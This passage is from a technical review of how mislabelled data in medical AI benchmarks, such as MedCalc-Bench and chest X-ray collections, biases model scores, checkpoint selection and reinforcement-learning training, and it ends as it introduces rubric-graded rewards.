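The audit relied on a single physician for each item. Its five agents also shared one underlying model and one set of instructions, which limits how well voting can catch their errors. A larger sample of the same kind would not fix either weakness. If each agent makes a particular slip 10% of the time, independently of the others, four or more will make it together on about one item in 2,200. But if a flaw in the shared model makes each agent misapply a scoring rule 90% of the time, at least four will give the same wrong answer 92% of the time.

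The first two phases gave similar estimates, 26.6% and 27.3%, but a shared misunderstanding could have affected both. The physicians' answers provide a better check. When they showed that the agents had consistently misread a rule, the researchers corrected the new labels for other items with the same question.

### Removing items instead of relabelling them

In an earlier review, *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) checked the test set by hand and had a board-certified clinician re-examine every questionable item. They removed 108 of 1,048 items, about a tenth, and treated the remaining labels as correct. Ye and colleagues disputed more than two and a half times as many items. Their agents recalculated every answer, whereas the clinician saw only items that had already raised suspicion, so the manual review was more likely to miss a wrong but plausible answer, such as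 a Glasgow score of 10.

Removing faulty items is safer than relabelling them, because the new labels may also be wrong. But it also removes the questions that have no valid answer, so the benchmark can no longer be used to test whether a model recognises such questions.

MedCalc-Bench can underrate models in some ways and overrate them in others, because wrong labels penalise correct answers, while checking only the final number can reward faulty reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the benchmark underrates models. Wang and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite. They report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under a stricter grading method, in which a language model checks the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer, and a mistake at any step fails the item.

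The stricter method still depends on the original pipeline. It compares the values a model extracts with those stored in the dataset and counts any mismatch as a failure. If GPT-4 misread a value and the clean-up did not remove the item, a model that reads the note correctly will fail at this step.

### Underrated models

In February 2026 Ye and colleagues tested four leading models, all with access to web search and code execution, on the 887 items that had new labels. The models' answers scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

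The original and new labels agree on 601 of the 887 items, so a model that always gave the new label would score about 68% on the original test. The four models already scored close to that, and a model could score much higher only by matching original labels that are probably wrong.

The size of the gain is uncertain. A language model with web search and code produced most of the new labels, and the tested models used the same tools, so they may share some of its errors. The comparison also leaves out the 160 items on which the agents did not agree, which are probably the hardest.

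### Scores from different versions

Khandekar and colleagues' benchmark has changed several times since its release. One of its creators posted versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025, followed in December by MedCalc-Bench-Verified. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations. The release notes mention repaired calculators and mismatched notes but give little detail about how the labels changed.

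A MedCalc-Bench score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the benchmark was used. Anthropic published results for its Claude models in January 2026 but did not specify the version. Ye and colleagues tested two of the models on both the original release and version 1.2, using the settings Anthropic described.

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Original release | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
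| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic's figures are closer to the results on the original release, so the company probably used that version. Sonnet scored almost 18 points higher on version 1.2 than on the original. Haiku, the smaller model, also scored higher on version 1.2 than Sonnet did on the original. Turning on web search changed the results by less than five points. Because version 1.2 also has different questions, corrected labels may explain only part of the increase.

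The Verified release still contains errors. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave GLM-4.6V the benchmark's own formula for each question, the model missed 198 of the 1,100 test items. GPT-5.2 then solved 140 of those. Krohn-Grimberghe traced 19 of the remaining 58 failures to the labels or the grading. Ten of the 19 came from the APACHE II fault, and in four others the units in the note conflicted with those used to compute the label.

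This is far below the error rate in the original release, but the two figures aren't comparable because Krohn-Grimberghe looked for faulty labels only among questions that both models missed. If either model had matched a wrong label, the audit would not have caught the error, and supplying the benchmark's formulas makes such matches more likely when a formula is faulty. GLM-4.6V scored 51.9% without the formulas and 81.5% with them, so much of a model's usual score depends on whether it recalls the formula the benchmark expects, which may be outdated or incorrect.

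Krohn-Grimberghe also compiled published results on the benchmark, which range from about 30% to 74%, but warns that they come from different versions of the benchmark and can't be compared directly. A researcher who picks the top method from such a list may be picking the one tested against the most favourable labels.

### Choosing a model by a biased score

When developers use a test to choose between models or checkpoints, bias in its labels can affect their choice even if they never train on those labels. A candidate gains points when its wrong answers match incorrect labels.

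Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 75 have correct labels, 10 have labels from a faulty script, and 15 have absurd labels that no model matches. Candidate A usually applies the script's rule correctly, while candidate B usually makes the same error as the script.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 75 correct labels | 68 | 65 |
| Matches among the 10 faulty-script labels | 0 | 8 |
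| Matches among the 15 absurd labels | 0 | 0 |
| **Test score** | **68** | **73** |
| Clinically correct answers on the first 85 items | 77 | 67 |

The developer would keep B, which scores five points higher but gives ten fewer correct answers. The absurd labels lower both scores equally, so they don't affect the choice. The faulty script does affect it, because only B makes the same error as the script.

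The Glasgow fault could influence a model in this way. A developer who trained only on the benchmark's training set would never reward a Glasgow answer, but a checkpoint that double-counted a component could still gain up to 20 matches on the test set. That is a gain of 1.9 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points between the top two models in Ye and colleagues' comparison on the original labels. The advantage would usually be smaller, since few models are likely to make exactly this mistake.

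Comparing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them shares an error with the labels. The same applies when researchers use a benchmark to choose between prompts or training methods. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, for example, presents a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning as state of the art, partly because of its MedCalc-Bench score. If a training method gains such a reputation from biased labels, researchers may use it to train other models.

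Developers could instead choose between checkpoints using only items that physicians have answered. But with 50 such items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to distinguish checkpoints that differ by two or three points.

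## Training the same model on original and corrected MedCalc-Bench labels

Biased training labels change the model itself, while biased test labels can lead a developer to choose a worse model. To measure the effect of training labels, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same MedCalc-Bench questions, one with the original labels and one with labels they had corrected. They first published the result in 2025, in *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, and added more tests in later versions of the paper. Theirs appears to be the only controlled comparison of this kind with medical labels.

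### Two copies of one model

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They relabelled 5,183 of the benchmark's training items with the procedure they had used for the test set. The agents agreed on new labels for 4,593 items, and both copies of the model were trained on all 4,593. Physicians reviewed only test items, so the corrected training labels came from the agents alone.

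The two runs used different labels but the same prompts, settings, random seed and question order. Each GRPO step used 256 questions, with eight rollouts per question. By step 300, each run had processed 76,800 questions, or nearly 17 passes through the data, so a wrong label could reward the same answer many times.

The reward for each rollout was

$$R = 0.1 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{readable answer}] + 0.9 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{answer within 5\% of the label}]$$

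where each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt allowed the model to answer "unknown" when a note clearly lacked essential information, but told it to do so sparingly. If the label was itself "unknown", only that answer earned the 0.9.

### Rewards for unanswerable questions

For example, the diabetic man's note gives no albumin value, so the corrected label for his anion gap is "unknown" instead of −2.75.

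| Model's answer | Reward with the original label | Reward with the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| −2.75 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 30 (assumes normal albumin) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "unknown" | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The correction swaps the rewards for −2.75 and "unknown". A model would hardly ever answer −2.75, so with the original label all eight rollouts would normally earn 0.1 and the model would learn nothing from the question. With the corrected label, the model can learn from it. For example, if two rollouts answer "unknown" and six give a number, the mean reward is 0.325, so the advantage is +0.675 for each "unknown" and −0.225 for each number.

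A plausible wrong label can do more harm. For the woman with dangerously low blood sugar, the original label was 139.392, and her measured sodium of 141 is within 5% of it. If six rollouts answer 141 and two answer "unknown", each 141 gets an advantage of +0.225 and each "unknown" gets −0.675. Both signs reverse with the corrected label. Declining to answer is the right response here, but training on the original label makes the model less likely to do so.

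These two questions are in the test set, so neither model trained on them. The corrected label was also "unknown" for 5.7% of the training items, or about 260. The original labels never include "unknown", so the model trained on those labels could not earn more than 0.1 for declining any question.

### Results

Ye and colleagues tested both models on the 50 disputed items that physicians had recomputed, on the 887 test items with corrected labels, and on three other question sets.

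| Test | Trained on corrected labels | Trained on original labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed items, scored against physicians' answers | 51.9% | 38.4% | 13.5 |
| 887 items, scored against the corrected labels | 71.4% | 62.6% | 8.7 |
| MedQA | 79.2% | 78.2% | 1.0 |
| MedCalc-Bench version 1.2 | 64.1% | 63.0% | 1.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 64.2% | 62.3% | 1.9 |

The gap of 8.7 comes from unrounded scores. The figures for the 50 items are averages over 20 checkpoints, taken every five steps from step 205 to step 300. The model scored 28% before training, so training on the original labels still improved its score by about 10 points, while training on the corrected labels improved it by about 24.

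The researchers also repeated the comparison with nine combinations of learning rate and drift penalty, and the model trained on corrected labels performed better every time.

### Why the gap shrinks on other tests

The last three rows of the table come from runs with less randomness in sampling. With more randomness, the gaps were 0.2 points on MedQA, 0.2 on version 1.2 and 1.4 on Verified. Across all these tests, Ye and colleagues estimate an average difference of 0.93 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.5.

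That interval is probably too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if all 150,048 sampled answers were independent, but they cover only 3,126 questions, each answered 16 times by the untrained model and by each of the two trained models. The answers for each set of labels also come from a single training run, so a different random seed could easily change a difference of less than one point.

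The paper attributes the smaller gap to the training signal's focus on clinical calculations and to the limited ability of an eight-billion-parameter model to transfer what it learns to other tasks. This is plausible for MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but it doesn't explain the results on the two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, which require the same kinds of calculation as the training set.

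The errors that remain in the Verified release may explain part of the difference. A model trained on the original labels may have learned some of the same errors, and would then gain points on the Verified release for wrong answers. But the confirmed errors are too few to explain most of the difference.

Unanswerable questions probably matter more. In the 887-item test, the correct response to 66 questions is "unknown", so a model that never gives that answer loses 7.4 percentage points. MedQA doesn't offer that option. In the Verified set, at least one of GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.2 matched the label on 1,042 of 1,100 items when Krohn-Grimberghe supplied the formulas, so nearly all those questions have an answer a capable model can reach. A model that has learned when to decline gains little on such a test, and it is marked wrong each time it declines unnecessarily.

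The corrected labels also depend on choices about which guideline to follow and which hospital visit to use. A model that learned the agents' choices would do well on the 887 items but could lose that advantage on labels with other conventions. If so, much of the 8.7-point gap comes from when the model declines to answer and which conventions it follows, and less from more accurate calculation. Knowing when to decline still has clinical value, even though these other tests can't measure it.

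### How reliable the larger gaps are

The agents that labelled the 887 test items also labelled the training items for the better-scoring model. If they consistently misread a scoring rule, that model could learn the mistake and get credit for it on the test. Physicians disagreed with the agents on 13 of the 50 disputed items. At that rate, about 74 of the 286 disputed test items would have a wrong corrected label, or 8.4% of the 887. The model would have to reproduce every one of the agents' errors to gain that much, so its unfair advantage must be smaller, but it could still account for a substantial part of the gap.

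Ye and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of the paper that the comparison was not strictly like for like. They argued that if the two sets of labels were practically interchangeable, both models would score about the same on either set, so a large gap would rule that out. This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that the labels differ in ways that affect training, not which model is clinically better.

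The physicians' answers are a fairer standard because they worked out most of them without seeing either label, and later versions of the paper use these answers for the main test. But the researchers chose the 50 items from a list ranked by how much the two labels disagreed. They treated any "unknown" as the greatest possible disagreement, so unanswerable questions are probably overrepresented. If the gap were 13.5 points on disputed items and zero on all others, it would be 3.7 points on the whole test set.

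Fifty questions are also very few. At an accuracy of about 45%, the standard error for one model is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{50}} = 0.07$$

or about seven percentage points. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how often each model beat the other. A gap of 13.5 points is about seven questions. If the model trained on corrected labels won seven questions and lost none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only once in 64 times. If it won 11 and lost four, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

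Averaging over 20 checkpoints doesn't solve this problem, because every checkpoint came from the same seed and answered the same 50 questions. An interval calculated from the checkpoints would be narrow, but it would only show how much accuracy varied late in one training run. The shaded band in the paper's chart for the 887 items has the same limitation, because it shows variation over a ten-step window.

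The 887-item result depends much less on the choice of questions. Its gap is about four times the standard error of 2.2 points, even before accounting for both models answering the same items. The nine comparisons with different settings also make a lucky run an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the labels made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the same set of labels would give the better score in all nine only once in 256 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share the same training and test questions, and they don't replace repeated runs with different seeds. In the noise-correction experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, two methods that should have been equivalent differed by 3.65 points.

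Both runs also left out the 590 training questions and 160 test questions on which the agents couldn't agree. These are probably among the hardest, and a developer using the original dataset would include them. Including them could widen the gap if their original labels are especially poor, or narrow it if the agents' labels for them are no better.

The two runs differed only in their labels, so the experiment gives strong evidence that changing the labels changed the trained model. The size of the effect is much less certain, even for this benchmark. It could be larger or smaller with another model or dataset, or with labels that physicians had checked.

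### Wrong rules or less learning

The model trained on original labels could have scored lower for several reasons. It may have learned particular mistakes from the labels, such as a wrong constant in an equation. It may have learned less because correct answers to many of its questions earned no reward. Or it may have stopped answering "unknown" because that answer was never rewarded.

These explanations predict different patterns in the 887 test items. The original and corrected labels agree on 601 items and differ on 220, and the corrected label is "unknown" for the other 66.

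| If the model trained on original labels... | 601 agreed items | 220 items with different answers | 66 "unknown" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned less overall | Behind | Behind, with scattered errors | Behind |
| learned rules from faulty labels | About level | Behind, often matching the original label | Little difference |
| stopped answering "unknown" | About level | About level | Far behind |

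To separate them, one would score both models on each group and count how often their wrong answers match the original label. The untrained model needs the same analysis, because it may already make some of the same mistakes. The published results don't include this breakdown, but they contain a few clues.

The model trained on the original labels did not learn all of their errors. Those labels agreed with the physicians on only 10 of the 50 disputed items, so a model that reproduced every error would have scored about 20%. This model scored 38.4%, up from 28% before training. It improved even on the kind of question where its labels were usually wrong, presumably because it also learned from correctly labelled questions.

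The two main gaps are also hard to reconcile if training on the original labels hurt the model only on disputed items. A gap of 8.7 points on 887 items is about 77 items. If all of these were among the 286 disputed items, the model trained on original labels would trail by 27 points there, twice the gap on the physicians' sample. It may have done worse on undisputed items as well, which would suggest it learned less overall. The agents' errors may also have inflated the 8.7-point gap, or the physicians' sample may have been unrepresentative.

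The third explanation could account for most of the difference, because never answering "unknown" explains up to 7.4 of the 8.7 points. In the physicians' sample, the original label and the physician's answer were both numbers for only 34 of the 50 items. Some of the other 16 may have been dates, but if even half of the 16 were unanswerable, the points lost on those could exceed the 13.5-point gap.

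The model could still have learned narrower mistakes. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* found that gaps in medical knowledge caused most of a model's failures before training and that reinforcement learning greatly reduced them. If training mainly teaches a model which formula to use, the model may well learn a faulty formula used to produce the labels. The kidney-function script, which uses the women's constant for men, is a good candidate. That calculator accounts for about 5% of the benchmark's training items, or roughly 240 of the 4,593 if the researchers sampled evenly. If the script already had this fault when the labels were computed, the model trained on them should underestimate kidney function in many men but not in women. The test set has at most 20 such questions, but a researcher could easily generate more by filling a template with invented patients.

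Another test would be to give both models the correct formula in the prompt. If the gap disappeared on questions with numerical answers, the models probably differed in the formulas they had learned. If it remained, they more likely differed in how they read the notes or did the arithmetic.

A database experiment provides similar evidence about one specific error. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, trained models to turn plain-English questions into database queries. Many of the original reference queries left out DISTINCT, a command that removes duplicates. Without it, a query that should count users might count someone once for every message they posted. A model trained on the uncorrected queries used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. The researchers take this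 as a sign that the model learned the error from its training data. As with the clinical calculations, the untrained model's score on the same 30 problems would help show whether training caused the error or failed to fix it.

Wrong labels may also do more general damage. In mathematics, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that models trained on wrong labels gave responses 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than those of a model trained on clean labels. The paper interprets this as a sign of weaker reasoning. Response lengths would be easy to compare in the medical experiment too, although a model that answers "unknown" may also write less.

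### Evidence from other training runs

Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment in medicine, so the closest evidence comes from database queries. Zhu and Kang's comparison of original and corrected BIRD items improves on the medical experiment by covering five models instead of one and by taking the training corrections and test answers from different people. But the share of faulty items was more than twice that in MedCalc-Bench, so the losses of 5.7 to 12.1 points don't imply similar sensitivity to errors.

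The database researchers Zhu, Choi and colleagues found that the benefit of better data can carry over to new tests. They corrected about 2,500 training items and used them to train a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Compared with training on the original dataset, this raised accuracy by 11 and 16 points on two verified versions of the same benchmark, and by 12 and 14 points on two parts of a different one. The result is consistent with Ye and colleagues' suggestion that larger models might transfer more of the benefit. However, Zhu, Choi and colleagues also corrected 26% of the questions and 18% of the background information supplied with them, so the improvement didn't come from better labels alone.

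Their work also shows the risk of relying on language models for corrections. A reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 was right about 90.6% of the errors it flagged, but it found only 24.5% of the errors in the data. The medical agents instead recalculated each answer without seeing the old label, so they may have missed fewer errors. But physicians didn't review the training labels, so the number of errors left in the "corrected" set is unknown.

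Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to improve clinical calculation. Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model, and *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* describes a larger one. Both projects aimed to improve training methods, and neither appears to have compared versions of the labels.

Published comparisons can rank scores together even when they use different answer keys. In Krohn-Grimberghe's list of 14 results, for example, the model trained on corrected labels ranks second with 71.4%, close behind a system that scored 73.95% on the original benchmark. The list also gives the test size as 1,047 items, although the 71.4% comes from the 887 items on which the agents agreed.

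Repeating the medical experiment would take fairly little computing, at 144 GPU-hours for each pair of runs. Ye and colleagues have also released their labels and code. Their nine comparisons with different settings used 1,296 GPU-hours, enough to have repeated the main comparison with nine different seeds instead.

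## Chest X-ray models trained on labels extracted from reports

MedCalc-Bench labels come from formulas, but the large public chest X-ray collections take their labels from the reports radiologists wrote for other doctors. Software converts each report into a list of diseases, and developers reward a model for finding those diseases in the image. A label can be wrong because the software misread the report or because the report omits something visible in the image.

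### From report to label

The most widely used labelling rules came with CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that first searches the report's summary for phrases that refer to any of 14 labels, which cover 12 kinds of abnormality, support devices such as tubes, and "No Finding". It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Finally, it combines the mentions of each label. Any positive mention makes the label positive, and otherwise any uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If the summary never mentions a disease, the program leaves that label blank.

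The program checks for "cannot exclude" first because a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would turn "cannot exclude pneumothorax" into a negative label. It still makes mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes an X-ray of a lymphoma patient with a fever that the program labelled as pneumonia, although the report concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

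Developers must also decide what to do with uncertain labels. In CheXpert's training set, pneumonia is positive in 2.4% of studies and uncertain in another 8.3%. Counting uncertain labels as positive instead of negative therefore makes pneumonia more than four times as common in the training data. Irvin and colleagues found that the better choice varied by disease. Models seemed to detect atelectasis (partial lung collapse) better when uncertain labels counted as positive, and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) better when they counted as negative.

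### What the reports leave out

Even software that extracted labels from reports perfectly would produce some that differ from radiologists' readings of the images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of human labels for the same 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and another radiologist labelled the report summaries without seeing the images. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) averaged only 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain labels.

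The report labels and image labels differ in systematic ways. Of the 151 studies in which the image readers saw an enlarged heart, 101 had a negative report label. Intensive-care patients have frequent X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. In 49 studies, the report label was positive for edema (fluid in the lungs) but the image label was negative. Radiologists writing reports could see earlier films and might write that edema had "decreased", while someone looking at only one image saw too little to call it edema.

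In 223 studies, the image readers marked an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest) and the report reader did not, the largest gap for any condition. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which told the report reader to mark only the most specific condition, so the report reader marked an enlarged heart instead of the broader label.

Labels that radiologists assign from images are also uncertain. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five radiologists agreed about atelectasis in only 232 of the 500 cases.

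### How ChexReason learned from these labels

In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained ChexReason on labels extracted from reports. They started from MedGemma-4B, a medical model with four billion parameters that accepts images and text. The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection, which the CheXpert program had labelled. They used only the positive labels, which in effect treats diseases labelled uncertain as absent.

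Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated 2,000 worked examples by Google's Gemini 2.5, which had seen the labels but wrote as if it were reasoning independently. GRPO followed on 1,000 other images, with four rollouts each. The researchers tried two rewards in separate runs. The "hard" reward measures the overlap between the predicted set of labels $\hat{Y}$ and the reference set $Y$:

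$$J = \frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y \cup \hat{Y}|}$$

One reward gives nothing for badly formatted responses and penalizes short ones. The other, called "nuanced", gives 100 points for an exact match and partial credit for individual labels. It subtracts points for false positives, especially common ones, and for repeating the same answer too often. The two rewards led to almost identical validation scores, 0.258 and 0.257.

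Either reward can penalize a correct observation. Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, but the report mentions only the fluid. Under the hard reward, a rollout that names both findings gets 1/2, and one that names only the fluid gets 1. If two of the four rollouts name both findings and the other two name only the fluid, the standard GRPO formula gives the complete answers an advantage of −1 and the incomplete ones +1. Because radiologists leave out enlarged hearts in a consistent way, the model could learn to leave them out too.

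### The gain on CheXpert and the loss on NIH

Berger and colleagues tested the model on 518 CheXpert images and on 488 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance with F1, which for one disease is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives. Macro-F1 averages this over the labels, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The NIH test has only nine of the 14 labels. The middle row below averages the published CheXpert scores over the same nine.

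| Test | Original MedGemma | After supervised stage | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 14 labels | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| CheXpert, the nine shared labels | 0.302 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
| NIH, nine labels | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |

The final model scored 23% higher than the supervised checkpoint on CheXpert (0.346, up from 0.282) and 19% lower on NIH (0.243, down from 0.299). Compared with the original MedGemma, it was slightly worse on CheXpert and no different on NIH.

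About two thirds of the CheXpert gain came from one label, lung opacity, which the NIH test doesn't include. On the nine shared labels, the gain was only about 4%. Five of these nine are also rare, with fewer than 50 positive cases each among the 500 studies that Jain and colleagues examined, so a few images can change their F1 considerably.

The scores for individual diseases suggest that GRPO largely reversed the supervised stage on CheXpert:

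| CheXpert label | Original MedGemma | After supervised stage | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.748 | 0.161 | 0.743 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.627 | 0.442 | 0.664 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.634 | 0.464 | 0.625 |
| Pneumonia | 0.400 | 0.143 | 0.400 |
| Edema | 0.174 | 0.385 | 0.132 |
| Consolidation | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.000 |

On ten of the 14 labels, the final score was closer to the original model's than to the supervised checkpoint's. The pattern was weaker on NIH, where this was true of five of the nine labels.

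### The comparison with NV-Reason-CXR-3B

Berger and colleagues argue that a much larger project failed in the same way. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which was trained from a general-purpose Qwen model. The supervised stage used 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports that a language model had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning. GRPO then made ten passes over all 227,000 studies, using their report-derived labels with the same overlap reward and no penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Macro-F1 on CheXpert rose from 0.497 after the supervised stage to 0.600 after GRPO.

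Berger and colleagues' finished model scored 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on NIH, which is 61% lower. They conclude that the problem comes from reinforcement learning itself, not from the small scale of their training.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because nobody has reported an NIH score for NV-Reason before GRPO. Its score may have risen during that stage. The Qwen model it started from scored 0.062 on NIH, so the two stages together improved it greatly, and it finished almost level with the best model in the comparison. A drop from CheXpert to NIH is also normal. The original MedGemma scored 33% lower on NIH, and ChexReason scored 30% lower.

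The two papers also report different CheXpert scores for NV-Reason, 0.600 in one and 0.755 in the other, although both used 518 test images. Neither paper explains the difference, which is more than twice ChexReason's gain from GRPO.

### Did GRPO fit a labelling convention?

Berger and colleagues suggest that ChexReason learned the labelling convention of its training data through GRPO. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert share a labelling schema, and the paper describes their definitions, level of detail and coding of uncertainty as identical. Learning this convention would therefore help the model on CheXpert but not on NIH, whose labels came from different software.

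Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary image classifiers on several X-ray collections for *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, and concluded that poor transfer between collections was due more to differences in labels than to differences in images. When other groups relabelled NIH images, their pneumonia labels matched the original ones with an F1 of only 10%. A lower score on NIH may therefore partly reflect errors in the NIH labels. ChexReason's image encoder was also frozen, so training could change only how the model used the visual features it already had.

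But the validation results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. According to the paper, the validation set was 500 random MIMIC-CXR images, which would come from the same hospital as the training data and be labelled by the same program. If GRPO had mainly taught the convention, validation scores should have risen a lot. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.253 to 0.258, even at the best checkpoint. Micro-F1, which pools all labels and so gives common ones more weight, fell from 0.415 to 0.391.

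The training and test labels may also come from different sources, although they have the same 14 names. Berger and colleagues describe CheXpert's labels as the output of the labelling program, but their 518 images match the number in the official test set, which radiologists labelled from the images. If these are the same images, the gain on CheXpert would be a gain in agreement with radiologists.

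The results could also be explained by other differences between the tests, because the hospital, patients, equipment and labels all change between CheXpert and NIH. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven image classifiers on MIMIC-CXR without reinforcement learning and measured how often each ranked an X-ray with a disease above one without it. This happened 76% to 89% of the time on new MIMIC-CXR images, but only 50% to 58% of the time on CheXpert images, where 50% is chance. The same program had labelled both collections, so sharing a schema did not prevent the drop.

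Visual shortcuts are one possible cause. NV-Reason once reported a collapsed lung and, when questioned, cited a chest drain as evidence. Myronenko and colleagues suspect that collapsed lungs and chest drains often appeared together in the training data. Such a shortcut could fail at another hospital even if the labels there were perfect.

A simpler explanation is that GRPO moved ChexReason back towards MedGemma's original behaviour, which suited CheXpert better than NIH. If so, ChexReason need not have learned a labelling convention from the 1,000 GRPO examples, though MedGemma may have learned one during its own medical training.

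### The same images under two labelling schemes

A researcher could isolate the effect of label bias by repeating the controlled MedCalc-Bench label swap with chest X-rays, this time using several random seeds. Two copies of the model would train on the same images, one with labels extracted from reports and the other with the majority view of radiologists who had looked only at the images.

The researcher would then test both models on new images from the same hospital, scoring their answers once with each type of label. If GRPO teaches a labelling convention, each model should do better than the other on the type of label it was trained with. If the hospital or its equipment matters more, both should lose accuracy on images from elsewhere with either type of label. Training two more copies on the same labels by imitation would show whether the effect is specific to reinforcement learning.

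The two labeling schemes must differ in substance, and switching labeling software would probably not be enough. Cohen and colleagues note that the two programs used to label MIMIC-CXR disagreed on at most 0.6% of positive and negative labels for any finding. *CheXthought* (2026) is more suitable because it pairs the original CheXpert reports with independent readings of each image by 2 to 36 radiologists.

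Part of the experiment needs no training. A researcher could score ChexReason's supervised and final checkpoints on the 500 studies that Jain and colleagues examined, which already have both kinds of label. If the gain between checkpoints were larger on the report labels than on the other labels, that would support the convention explanation.

### When the report is the input

Models trained on a related task improved despite imperfect labels. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, trained three small language models to read a radiology report and list the diseases it documents. They used 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports labelled by GPT-4o for both supervised training and GRPO. The reward was 0.8 times the average of precision and recall, plus 0.2 times a score for format, which had to include some reasoning.

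| | ChexReason | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | X-ray image | Text of the report |
| Source of training labels | Rule-based program reading reports | GPT-4o reading reports |
| GRPO examples | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Test labels | CheXpert (probably radiologists reading images); NIH (software reading reports) | Radiologists reading reports |
| Effect of GRPO | Macro-F1 up 23% on CheXpert, down 19% on NIH | Micro-F1 up in eight of nine comparisons |

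The nine comparisons cover three models, each tested on 100 reports from MIMIC-CXR, 50 from NIH and 50 from MIDRC, another imaging collection. Micro-F1 rose in every comparison except Qwen on MIDRC, where it fell from 0.670 to 0.661. On MIMIC-CXR, Qwen's score rose from 0.644 to 0.729. Llama's score on MIDRC rose from 0.895 to 0.967, although it had trained only on Boston reports.

The most important difference is whether the label is meant to describe the report or the image. If an X-ray shows an enlarged heart but the radiologist doesn't mention it, "no enlarged heart" is correct for a model that lists the diseases in the report but wrong for a model that reads the image. GPT-4o's labels were also fairly accurate for listing the diseases in reports, with a micro-F1 of 0.826 against human annotators on the MIMIC-CXR reports. In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, even a radiologist's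 labels from reports matched the image labels with an average F1 of only 0.47 to 0.56.

Wei and colleagues also tested their models on 1,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o. If GRPO had mainly taught the models GPT-4o's errors, the gains should have been larger on these labels than on the radiologists' labels. They were smaller, and Llama's score fell slightly, from 0.809 to 0.804. But the radiologists labelled different reports, which had more diseases on average. This favours GRPO because it mainly helped the models miss fewer diseases.

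Some of the improvement also depended on voting. The researchers generated five answers per report and took the majority vote, for both the supervised and the final models. Without voting, Llama's average F1 on the MIMIC-CXR reports fell from 0.752 before GRPO to 0.740 after it, while the other two models still improved.

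## Rubrics graded by language models

A program can compare a list of diseases with a reference list, but it can't check a paragraph of advice in the same way. For free-text answers, developers use rubrics, which are sets of weighted criteria that physicians or a language model write for each question. During training, another language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

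Bias can enter in two ways. The grader can mark criteria wrongly, or it can mark them all correctly while the rubric itself rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both. They calculate the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 if not. Negative weights are for undesirable content, so an answer earns those points by leaving it out.

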